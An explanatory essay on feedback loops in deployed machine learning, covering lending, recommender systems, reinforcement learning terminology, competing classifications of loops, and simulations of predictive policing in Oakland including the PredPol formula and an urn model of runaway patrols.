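# Feedback loops in deployed machine learning and their risks to society

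## What a feedback loop is and why a one-time test misses it

A feedback loop in machine learning is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the inputs, data or rewards that the system later receives. Machine learning means fitting a computer model to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. Many organisations act on such predictions, such as banks when they lend, police forces when they plan patrols, and websites when they choose what to show. Their actions change people's lives and the records kept about them. An organisation that later trains a model on these records is training it partly on the consequences of its own earlier decisions.

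Suppose a lender has ten years of records on past borrowers' incomes, debts and credit scores, and on whether they repaid. The lender fits a model that uses an applicant's details to estimate the probability of repayment, and it approves anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off, say 80 percent. A year later, it adds the new loans, some repaid and some in default, to its records and fits the model again.

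Until the first approval, this is static machine learning, which means training and testing on a fixed dataset as if deployment did not change the world the data came from. Retraining means fitting the deployed model again on data collected since its release. In the meantime, the applicants may have changed. A change in the population or data a model is used on, compared with its training data, is called distribution shift. Some of the shift has outside causes, such as a factory closing or interest rates rising, but the lender's own decisions also cause some of it. People it refused may have stopped applying, people who repaid now have better credit scores, and the new records contain no repayment outcome for anyone the lender turned away.

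*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this pipeline using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how connected processes change over time. In an open-loop system, signals run one way, from applicant to recorded details to prediction to decision. In a closed-loop system, the decision feeds back into an earlier stage, and the paper distinguishes five routes by which this happens.

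Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. If the lender could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it rejected, its dataset would grow in the same way whatever the model decided. Pagan and colleagues class that case as an open-loop system with memory. A loop can also form without retraining. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, which the unchanged model takes as input at the next application.

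### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies a deviation and a balancing loop damps it. Suppose the average credit score in one town is 10 points below that of the next town, and that each round of lending changes the gap by some fraction *a* of its current size:

next gap = (1 + *a*) × current gap

If *a* is 0.2, the gap goes from 10 to 12 to 14.4. This could happen if people with low scores get fewer loans and so have fewer chances to build up a record of repayment. If *a* is −0.5, the gap goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5, perhaps because the lender offers people with low scores small loans that they can easily repay. If *a* is −2.2, the correction is too strong. The gap goes from 10 to −12 to 14.4, so the towns change places every round and move further apart. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system settles down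 rather than whether its feedback is reinforcing or balancing. Balancing feedback can be unstable, as in the third case, and reinforcing feedback is guaranteed to be unstable only in linear systems like this one. In practice, a credit score has a floor, so the gap would stop growing somewhere. The system would then be stable, but it might have settled at a point where hardly anyone in the poorer town can borrow.

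Engineers call the two types positive and negative feedback, which can be confusing because "negative" tends to mean harmful outside engineering. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses "negative feedback loop" to describe how prison reduces people's access to finance and so raises reoffending. An engineer would call that loop positive because it amplifies the original problem.

Feedback loops can be useful. A thermostat, for example, works only because the room temperature feeds back into the decision to run the furnace. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that began by underestimating the interests of one group of users by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the system recommended items and recorded the clicks, the average error fell to about zero over 50,000 steps. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that new clicks accurately reflect what users want. If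 an organisation's new data misrepresent people, there is no reason to expect the error to shrink in the same way.

### Reinforcement learning, and the lender as a slow case of it

A thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a rule by trial and error, by learning which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for these systems, explains the parts of reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. The state summarises the current situation, such as what the user has watched and skipped. The action is the next video to play. The reward is a number the system receives after acting, such as the minutes the user watched, and the designer chooses it to measure good behaviour. The policy is the rule that maps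 states to actions. The learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to increase the total reward, so the designer does not have to describe good behaviour.

How far ahead the total runs is the planning horizon, the number of future steps of reward that count when the system evaluates an action. With a horizon of *H* steps the quantity to maximise is

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … + *γ*^(*H*−1)*r*_(*H*−1)

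where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1; anything below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Say a lender can charge a customer a punishing rate, earn 100 this year and lose the customer, or charge a moderate rate and earn 60 a year for three years. With a horizon of one year the punishing rate wins, 100 to 60. With a horizon of three years and *γ* at 0.9, the moderate rate is worth 60 + 54 + 48.6 = 162.6, and it wins easily.

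A longer horizon is not always wiser, though it looks wiser here. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead.

The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without any earlier history. The model therefore explicitly represents how actions affect the world. Ordinary supervised learning, the kind the lender uses, leaves this effect out. It fits a model to examples with known answers and judges it by accuracy. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) treats supervised learning as the special case in which the reward is accuracy and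 the horizon is one step. All the terms after *r*₀ disappear, so the total reward excludes anything the prediction might cause later.

Bandit problems, named after slot machines, lie between the two. In them, a system chooses among actions and collects rewards, but its choices do not change the environment. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) contrasts the partial feedback available to a system that acts with the full feedback of supervised learning, where the true answer is available for every prediction. A lender gets partial feedback, as a bandit player does, because it finds out what happened to the loans it made but never what would have happened to the loans it refused.

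If the lender retrains its model every year, the process is recognisably reinforcement learning (RL), with managers doing part of the work. The state is the current pool of applicants and their credit histories, the actions are approvals and refusals, and the policy is the model together with the cut-off. Each year the lender revises the policy based on the previous policy's results. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "human-driven RL" for companies that deploy ordinary models strategically, and they note that supervised models retrained on fresh data can produce the same kinds of feedback.

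The lender's system only partly resembles a reinforcement learner. Its training procedure still maximises accuracy one step at a time, without favouring a model for how it will change next year's applicants. A reinforcement learner would also explore by making some doubtful loans to see how they turn out, whereas a cautious lender makes none. The loop still runs, but the changes it causes are side effects that the training procedure does not reward.

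### What a score on held-out data leaves out

Before release, the lender sets aside perhaps a fifth of its old records, fits the model on the rest, and compares the model's predictions with the outcomes in the held-back records. This is a sound way to catch a model that has merely memorised its examples. It estimates how often the model would be wrong about people from the same population and under the same lending practices as those in the old records.

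Call that population *P*₀. Once the lender starts to act on the model, applicants and outcomes come from a different population, *P*₁, which depends on the model the lender released. A larger sample from *P*₀ does not help, because the model had not yet deterred anyone in it from applying or set an interest rate that led them to default. A fairness score also describes only *P*₀. Even if the model makes equally many mistakes about men and women in the held-out records, it may not do so in *P*₁, because the lender's decisions may shift the two groups differently.

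Testing again on fresh data only partly solves the problem. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, write the process as *f*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ(*f*ₜ), where *f*ₜ describes the data at step *t* and *D*ₜ is one full round of sampling, training and delivering predictions. The usual theory assumes that the data keep the same distribution, or at least drift for reasons unconnected with the model. Neither assumption holds in a feedback loop. For example, if buyers follow a model's forecasts of house prices, the sale prices that come back as new data are partly the model's own output. In one of the two limits that Veprikov and colleagues derive, the model's errors shrink towards zero. An annual test would then show accuracy improving, partly because people had done what the model predicted. They checked the theory only on two synthetic datasets,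 so their work shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

### Two early warnings

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and fellow engineers at Google described feedback loops as a maintenance problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They borrowed the idea of technical debt, the extra work programmers create for the long term when they choose a quick solution over a sound one. They observed that live systems that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do. They called this difficulty "analysis debt".

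In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it will later be trained on, as the lender's does. In a hidden one, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews, so improving either one changes what users click on in both. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment firms whose stock-market models react to each other's trades, including trades caused by bugs. Infrequent retraining slows a loop down, which makes it harder to notice.

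Sculley and colleagues suggested partial remedies for direct loops, such as adding some randomness to the system's choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. To deal with changes in the outside world more generally, they recommended monitoring the live system, because tests before release cannot show that it keeps working as intended. One of their checks compares the distribution of predicted outcomes with that of observed outcomes, though they admit that a useless model that always predicts the average would pass it.

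According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), the word "debt" wrongly implies that a debt-free state is possible, because feedback is part of what applied machine learning is. This objection applies better to hidden loops than to direct ones. A lender can weaken a direct loop by approving a few applicants at random and learning from them, but engineers can't remove a hidden loop that runs through the stock market. Sculley and colleagues wrote that not all debt is bad and that all of it needs servicing, which doesn't imply that it can all be cleared.

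The second warning came from research on fairness. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, named five "traps" for researchers who treat fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs. One of them, the ripple effect trap, is the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters.

Selbst and colleagues give the example of a judge who receives a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. She may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion, and her habits may change as she sees more scores. Her idea of the task may also change. At sentencing, a score for the risk of reoffending is relevant to only one of at least seven accepted reasons for punishment, which is to prevent further crimes by locking people up.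 She may neglect the other reasons because this one has a number attached. Selbst and colleagues also point to reactivity, the well-documented tendency of people to change their behaviour when someone measures it.

A vendor may guarantee that, with certain thresholds, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. That guarantee may fail if judges follow the system's recommendations only some of the time, because this changes the effective thresholds. It may be meaningless if judges depart from the recommendations in a biased way.

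Both groups gave reasons to look for these effects, but neither measured how common or how large they are. Sculley and colleagues drew on experience with Google's systems, and Selbst and colleagues drew on sociological studies of other technologies.

### Two literatures on feedback

*Reward Reports* is a proposal by Gilbert and colleagues for documenting systems that change after release. When they surveyed related work, they judged that critical discussion of what feedback does to people and institutions was more common in research on static machine learning than in reinforcement learning. One might expect the reverse, because the mathematics of reinforcement learning includes the effect of actions on the world.

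On the static side, they cite Matias and Wright's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, Lucherini and colleagues' *T-RECS* tool for simulating the societal impact of recommender systems, and a paper by Reader and colleagues on models for understanding and quantifying feedback in societal systems. In reinforcement learning, they found growing awareness of risk. They cite two broad surveys of the challenges, Gilbert's on the political economy of reinforcement learning and one by Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby on its societal implications. They also list technical attempts to address the risks: Carroll and colleagues on preference shift in recommender systems, Evans and Kasirzadeh on "user tampering", Wen and colleagues on fairness in sequential decisions, and Zhan and colleagues on recommenders that take account of content providers. They add work by Bai and colleagues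 on training language models with feedback, and two books for general readers, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

The evidence for this is thin. Gilbert and colleagues give no counts, and they support the static side with three citations, one of which is to simulation software. The observation is still plausible, and part of the explanation may be exposure, since critics could observe static systems already deployed in courts, police departments and online. The 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues said that the big social media sites still relied largely on static models adapted to viewing histories, while Google was only beginning to push towards reinforcement learning.

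A lender who keeps retraining a model has both a feedback loop and most of the structure of a reinforcement learner, so the difference in attention cannot be explained by static systems having loops and reinforcement learners lacking them. The mechanical difference is how far ahead the system optimises. A one-step learner changes people by accident, while a learner with a longer horizon can score higher by changing them. Two separate questions are whether that difference appears outside simulations and whether the evidence for the older worries about policing and credit is firmer than the evidence for the newer ones. The answers may favour different sides.

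## The kinds of feedback loop

A lender can create a feedback loop by scaring off applicants or by charging interest rates that push borrowers into default. The first loop changes who applies and the second changes who repays, and they would need different remedies. Two classifications help distinguish such cases. Pagan and colleagues sort loops by which part of the decision process the decision changes. Gilbert and colleagues sort them by whether the change happens inside or outside what the system observes and optimises.

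### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues describe a process that begins with a population, some of whom apply for a loan. Each applicant has a real ability to repay, *θ*, which nobody can observe directly. The lender sees only features *x*, such as a credit score, and later an outcome *y*, whether the borrower repaid. The lender's decision can affect every stage except the prediction itself, which applies the model to a new case.

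A *sampling feedback loop* changes who applies. If the lender refuses most applicants from one district, their neighbours may not bother to apply. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native speakers. Non-native speakers may stop using them, so the recordings for retraining come mostly from native speakers and the assistants get worse at understanding everyone else. The company may not notice, because the users who left no longer appear in its data.

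An *individual feedback loop* changes *θ*. For example, a plumber who borrows to buy a van may earn more and become better able to repay the next loan. A *feature feedback loop* changes *x*, as when a credit score rises after a repayment. The score can change even if the person does not. If receiving a loan raised it, the lender's approval would improve the applicant's record before she had repaid anything.

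An *outcome feedback loop* changes *y* before anyone observes it. The lender may approve a risky applicant at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Pagan and colleagues also describe a medical case, in which doctors give a patient only palliative care because a model predicts that the patient will die. The patient then dies, although a curative treatment might have worked. Such an effect is a loop only if someone uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model.

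Finally, a *model feedback loop* changes which cases enter the training data. This happens because the lender has no outcomes for applicants it refused, a problem called selective labels. Employers and police forces have the same gap in their records.

One loan decision can set off all five loops, but at different speeds. A higher interest rate affects the outcome of that loan, while discouraged applicants are missing only from later rounds. A lender that reviews its first year of results might therefore catch the extra defaults but miss the people it had deterred. The loops also need different remedies. Approving a few applicants at random fills the gap in the training data, but to learn whether a high rate caused a default, the lender would have to vary the rate.

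Pagan and colleagues checked their classification against 27 papers, mostly on fairness, and could classify every example. Fourteen of the papers deal with feature loops, but only three deal with sampling loops and three with outcome loops. These counts reflect which loops researchers have chosen to model, which may not be the ones that matter most in practice.

### When people respond on purpose

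Some loops have what Pagan and colleagues call an "adversarial" variant, in which people deliberately change something to get a better decision. The term means only that their goals differ from the decision-maker's, not that they are malicious.

Suppose the lender publishes its criteria. If an applicant responds by paying off her debts, she becomes a safer borrower, and this is an adversarial individual loop. If she instead opens several credit lines because the model favours them, she improves only her measured features, and this is an adversarial feature loop. The two are hard to distinguish even in theory. Pagan and colleagues found that many studies assume a change in people's real qualifications when they often mean a change in the measured ones.

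People can also try to change the model itself. Members of a trade association might put the same unusual job title on their loan applications and then repay early, so that the retrained model associates the title with reliability. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes such strategies for users who want a music platform to give emerging artists a fairer share of its recommendations. None of the 27 papers contains an example of an adversarial sampling or outcome loop, though a boycott of the lender might qualify as an adversarial sampling loop.

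### What the loops do to bias

Each loop can affect a particular kind of bias. Sampling and model loops affect *representation bias*, where the data leave out part of the population. Individual loops affect *historical bias*, where the data describe people accurately but reflect the effects of earlier unfair treatment on them. Feature and outcome loops affect *measurement bias*, where the recorded quantities represent the real ones less accurately for some groups than for others.

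To show this, Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. The platform recommends the item when it predicts more than a 50 percent chance of a click, and it retrains after every round. In four of the five runs, average interest in the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 in Group 1 and 0.3 in Group 2. In the fifth, the feature run, it is 0.5 in both groups.

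| Loop | What the simulation assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size | Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps |
| Individual | A recommendation raises a user's interest, and the lack of one lowers it | The groups move towards opposite extremes |
| Feature | New clicks measure interest accurately | The platform stops underestimating Group 2 |
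| Model | The platform learns only from users who saw the item | Errors vanish quickly for Group 1 and slowly for Group 2 |
| Outcome | A recommendation makes a click 20% more likely, and the lack of one makes it 20% less likely | Predictions settle about 0.2 above Group 1's real interest and 0.2 below Group 2's |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. Their results suggest that a loop can also create bias, since the sampling run began with groups of almost equal size and the outcome run began with an unbiased model. The bias in the outcome run would also be hard to catch with an ordinary accuracy test, because the retrained model predicts clicks well and is wrong only about the interest behind them, which the platform can't see.

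These results follow quite directly from the assumptions in the middle column. If recommendations didn't shift people's interests in the way assumed in the individual run, nothing would make the groups drift apart. The simulations show that each effect is possible, but not how large it would be in any real system.

### Control, behaviour and exogenous feedback

Gilbert and colleagues start from reinforcement learning. *Control feedback* runs from observation to action. The lender's model and cut-off turn an applicant's current details into a decision, and earlier decisions helped shape those details. The rule stays the same throughout, as in cruise control, which measures a car's speed and adjusts its acceleration.

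In *behaviour feedback*, data changes the policy. This happens when the lender retrains its model or moves its cut-off based on last year's results. The 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues contrasts an ordinary thermostat, which has only control feedback, with a smart thermostat that could check how steady it has kept the temperature and adjust how quickly it turns on the furnace.

*Exogenous feedback* occurs when a system changes the wider domain in ways that its formal specification leaves out. The specification is the designer's account of the states, observations, actions and rewards. For example, if smart thermostats spread through a region, they may change the load on its power grid and even people's idea of a comfortable home, but a thermostat's specification includes neither.

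Traffic in Los Gatos, California, is a good example, although Gilbert and colleagues use it to make a different point, about how predictions lead to actions. They attribute the congestion on the town's suburban roads directly to drivers and indirectly to routing algorithms, which had predicted a short cut that scaled poorly. A back road may be the quickest route for one car but slow once an app has sent a thousand cars down it.

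Suppose a navigation app observes the speed on each road and minimises each driver's travel time. When a traffic jam lowers the speed on a road, the app sends the next drivers elsewhere. This is control feedback, and it happens within the system. But the app's specification has no term for residents who can't get out of their own street, or for what the town might do about the problem. If the town closed the road or put in speed bumps, it would change the network on which the app plans later routes, which would be exogenous feedback.

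Designers could in principle bring such effects inside the specification by giving the system observations rich enough to detect them and a planning horizon long enough to take them into account. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is achievable in practice and regard some exogenous feedback as unavoidable.

Gilbert and colleagues' term "exogenous feedback" can be confusing because Pagan and colleagues use "exogenous" for shifts with an outside cause, such as a pandemic, and "endogenous" for shifts that the deployed model causes. Exogenous feedback therefore produces what Pagan and colleagues would call an endogenous shift.

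### Where the classifications disagree

Both classifications draw in part on *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), by Roel Dobbe, Sarah Dean, Thomas Gilbert and Nitin Kohli. It suggested that machine learning systems in feedback with society may be better described as reinforcement learning. Pagan and colleagues follow its use of dynamical systems theory, and Dean and Gilbert later developed Reward Reports.

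The categories still don't match. Gilbert and colleagues would class yearly retraining on outcomes for every applicant, refused or not, as behaviour feedback, but Pagan and colleagues would not class it as a model loop. The white paper also suggests that YouTube's recommendations might push video creators towards outrage and conspiracy. This is exogenous feedback, but Pagan and colleagues' process has no place for creators because it begins with the person the model makes a prediction about.

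The same loop can fall on either side of the line that Gilbert and colleagues draw, depending on what the system is specified to optimise. If a lender's model predicts only whether the current loan will default, growth in the borrower's income is outside its specification. The specification would include that growth if the system tracked her income and maximised profit over ten years.

A video site that recommends longer videos will tend to record longer viewing times, even if nobody's taste has changed. Pagan and colleagues would call this a feature loop without an individual loop. Gilbert and colleagues would call it control feedback if the site uses the recorded times to choose the next video, and behaviour feedback as well if it trains on them. They would apply the same labels if the extra minutes came from a real change in taste. Pagan and colleagues' distinction is more useful here,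 but it depends on *θ*, which the site can't observe, so the site may be unable to tell which of the two loops it has.

A chatbot whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) never change is easier to classify using the categories of Gilbert and colleagues. It has control feedback, because each reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one. Its effects on web search and on writing are exogenous feedback. Behaviour feedback occurs only when the developer updates something, though not necessarily the weights. Gilbert and colleagues mention better prompts alongside further training, so rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions in response to complaints would seem to count. They also treat GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as successive versions within one larger adaptive system. Under the other classification, the chatbot could be said to have a feature loop through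 the conversation, and an individual loop if the user's opinions shift. These categories fit loosely, because a chatbot makes no single decision about a person and has no later outcome to check.

The hardest case is a decision that alters an outcome nobody records. Suppose the lender charges a ruinous rate, sells the loan the next day and never learns that the borrower defaulted. Pagan and colleagues would not call this an outcome loop, because nobody uses the outcome again. It isn't control or behaviour feedback either. It might be exogenous feedback, since Gilbert and colleagues require only that the domain shift in response to the system, not that the shift affect the system in turn. If enough such defaults ruined local businesses and changed who applies next year, the effect would return to the system by another route and form a loop. If the effect never returns, the harm occurs without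 a loop, and a search for feedback loops would miss it.

### Telling a loop from other causes

In *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, Matias and Wright (2022) define feedback more narrowly, as people and algorithms reacting to each other in ways that change the algorithm without further work by engineers. This definition covers a ranking that updates itself with every click, but not a chatbot with fixed weights, and perhaps not a lender's model that staff retrain once a year.

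They name six patterns by their effect on people. Reinforcing feedback makes a person's behaviour more consistent with their past, and herding draws people towards whatever is already popular. Suppressing hides opportunities or views from a group. Clustering brings together people who behave alike, while dividing sets groups against each other. Optimising steers people towards behaviour that benefits someone else, as when Uber's software nudges drivers to take fewer breaks. The same pattern can do good or harm. Herding helped spread the message of Black Lives Matter activists, and it also spread stolen photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence on Reddit, a discussion site that ranks posts by votes.

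Matias and Wright argue that a test for bias would not have helped Lawrence, because Reddit would be no better if it promoted stolen pictures of men just as much. They want researchers to develop a way of assessing feedback that is at least as useful as the concept of bias, but they don't offer a measure. *Models for understanding and quantifying feedback in societal systems* (Reader, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2022) treats quantification as a modelling problem and covers more than a single organisation's decisions.

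A small extension of the credit-score example shows why measurement is difficult. Suppose the gap between two towns also grows by a fixed amount *b* each round for reasons unrelated to lending, such as the slow decline of an industry:

next gap = (1 + *a*) × current gap + *b*

If the gap grows from 10 to 12, the cause may be the loop (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0) or the industry (*a* = 0, *b* = 2). A third observation can distinguish them, because the gap would next be 14.4 if the loop were the cause and 14 if the industry were. But this requires *a* and *b* to stay constant, and in a real town a difference of 0.4 points could easily be noise.

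The effects of algorithms are harder to isolate in real cases. According to Matias and Wright, it has been hard to study how far algorithms divide society because polarisation and racial resentment in the United States are older than the algorithms, and because politicians and media companies profit from these divisions and sustain them. People also adapt to attempts to fix the problem. When Instagram restricted searches for content about self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, the people promoting that content adapted and gained popularity. Comparing Instagram before and after would mix the effect of the restrictions with the effect of their response.

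Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists further mistakes in this kind of research. One is treating what users do as evidence of what they want, which is the same problem as using viewing time to measure taste. Another is inferring effects on individuals from regional averages. If political hostility is higher in regions with more internet use, the hostile people there may not be the ones who are online.

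Engineers face a similar problem when they use measured data to estimate how an aeroplane or a power grid behaves, a field called system identification. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* recommends drawing ideas from this field but warns that social systems are harder to model. Researchers can make progress by deliberately changing one part of the loop and observing what follows. Matias and Wright favour field experiments with public consent and careful oversight, and they cite one in which an online community learned how to keep Reddit's algorithm from promoting harmful content without altering the software.

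Sometimes a company's update to its own algorithm provides the change needed to test for a feedback loop. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* examines the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value on the property website Zillow. When Zillow updates the algorithm, estimates can change for reasons unrelated to the local market, so if sellers and buyers then behave differently, the new estimates are the likely cause. The study found that listings and sales responded significantly to the Zestimate, and that Zillow quickly revised its estimates for a home and comparable ones after a listing or sale. Together, these effects form a complete feedback loop in a real market. In the study's simulations, errors soon died away instead of building up through the loop.

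## Loops through the training data

Because of selective labels, the lender sees repayment only for applicants it approved, which can make it too optimistic or too pessimistic about everyone else. If *x* is an applicant's recorded details, *y* is repayment and *d* = 1 means approval, the lender wants P(*y* | *x*), the chance that someone with those details would repay. Its records contain only P(*y* | *x*, *d* = 1), the chance among people it approved. The two can differ if approval depended on anything outside the records. Suppose 100 applicants have the same income and debts on paper. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 40 who seem most reliable, and 36 of those repay. If half of the other 60 would also have repaid, the true repayment rate is 66 percent, but the rate in the records is 90 percent.

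A model fitted to these records would approve all 100, and the resulting defaults would soon expose the mistake. The opposite mistake can last much longer. If the model so badly underestimates a group's likelihood of repaying that the lender refuses everyone in it, there will be no repayments to show that the model is wrong.

A refused applicant leaves a visible gap in the lender's data, but a crime that nobody records looks the same as no crime. This matters for predictive policing, which uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The best-studied systems forecast places. Police patrol the places with the highest forecasts, and the crimes they find there go into the records used for the next forecast.

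### The Oakland simulation

PredPol, an American company founded in 2012, sold one of the most widely used systems. Its software divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and estimates a crime rate for each, using a formula borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's background rate and the *tᵢ* are the times of earlier incidents there. Each incident raises the predicted rate by *θω*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula treats a burglary that a resident reported the same way as a drug offence that an officer came across on patrol.

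*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied this algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To judge the records against an independent estimate of drug use, Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most people in those neighbourhoods were non-white and had low incomes.

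Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The simulated patrols added nothing to the data, so this disparity came entirely from records the police already had, not from a feedback loop.

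The loop appears only in a second simulation, in which Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. They fed the extra crimes into later forecasts, and the predicted crime rate in targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20 percent was an assumption about how much more crime officers would find, so the simulation doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a real city.

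PredPol objected that it did not use arrests or drug offences in its forecasts. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents without an arrest. She also argued that the main point doesn't depend on the choice of data. Even if a police force started with perfectly representative records, they would become unrepresentative once patrols added more crimes from the places the algorithm had picked. She is right about the mechanism, but its strength depends on how many of the recorded crimes come from patrols, and patrols find drug offences more easily than burglaries.

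### An urn that sends out patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to a model simple enough to analyse exactly. An urn contains red and black balls, which stand for recorded incidents in areas A and B. Each day a single police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour, which makes her more likely to patrol that area again.

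Suppose the areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the officer has a two-in-three chance of going to A the next day. Each later discovery changes the proportions less, because the urn is fuller, and eventually they settle. The long-run share of red balls is random and follows a beta distribution, Beta(*n*ᴬ, *n*ᴮ), where *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The crime rate affects only how long the proportions take to settle.

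If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. A larger starting record makes the result much less random but preserves any imbalance in the record. In Lum and Isaac's data, Oakland's two busiest areas had 609 and 379 past incidents. If the urn started with those counts, the first area would eventually get about 62 percent of patrols, give or take about 3 points, and more patrols would never correct the imbalance, even if crime were equally common in both areas.

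Now suppose that a patrol has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. Let *x* be B's share of the balls. On a given day, the officer goes to B and discovers a crime with probability 0.11*x*, and she goes to A and discovers one with probability 0.10(1 − *x*). The probability that the next new ball belongs to B is therefore

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

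At *x* = 50 percent this comes to 52.4 percent, which is B's true share of the crime and where the urn should stop if patrols should be proportional to crime. But at *x* = 52.4 percent, the formula gives 54.8 percent. The result is higher than *x* for every share between 0 and 100 percent, so B's share keeps rising on average, and in the long run all patrols go to B. B's small lead counts twice because B has slightly more crime and also gets more visits from officers who can record it.

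This result gives the urn's eventual composition but not how long it takes to get there. If the urn starts with many balls in equal numbers, B's count grows on average as the 1.1th power of A's. When A's count has grown tenfold, B's share is only about 56 percent. For B's share to reach 90 percent, A's count would have to grow about 3.5 billionfold. No police force will keep records for that long, so the runaway is mostly theoretical when crime rates are similar and the urn has a full memory.

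Forgetting old data speeds up the feedback loop, because new discoveries are no longer diluted by an ever larger stock of old ones. PredPol's formula gives less weight to older incidents and uses only a limited window of data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this in an urn model, where balls represent recorded incidents, by giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round. They took 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day as the true rates for Oakland's two busiest areas, so the busiest should receive 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7 percent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100 percent.

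They also simulated a year of patrols 300 times with the PredPol algorithm itself. The busiest area's share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct value.

### What residents' reports change

Residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In an extended version of the model, both areas add reported crimes every day at their true rates, while the officer adds discovered crimes only from the area she visits. Call the busiest area's share of the balls *x* and the two crime rates *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the expected additions are

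busiest area: ½*λ*₁ + ½*λ*₁*x* = ½*λ*₁(1 + *x*)

other area: ½*λ*₂ + ½*λ*₂(1 − *x*) = ½*λ*₂(2 − *x*)

The urn settles when new balls arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in it. Setting *x* equal to the busiest area's share of the additions gives a quadratic equation, which for the Oakland rates is

0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599. Ensign and colleagues also compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had 2.36 incidents a day, and the same calculation applies. The table gives the long-run shares when nothing is removed from the urn.

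| Records the patrols depend on | Busiest area against second busiest | Busiest area against random area |
|---|---|---|
| True share of crime | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, equal weights | 59.9% | 65.9% |

Reports from residents reduce the error without removing it. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some error remains, but its size also matters, since an error of 3 to 5 percentage points is much smaller than the error from sending every patrol to one place.

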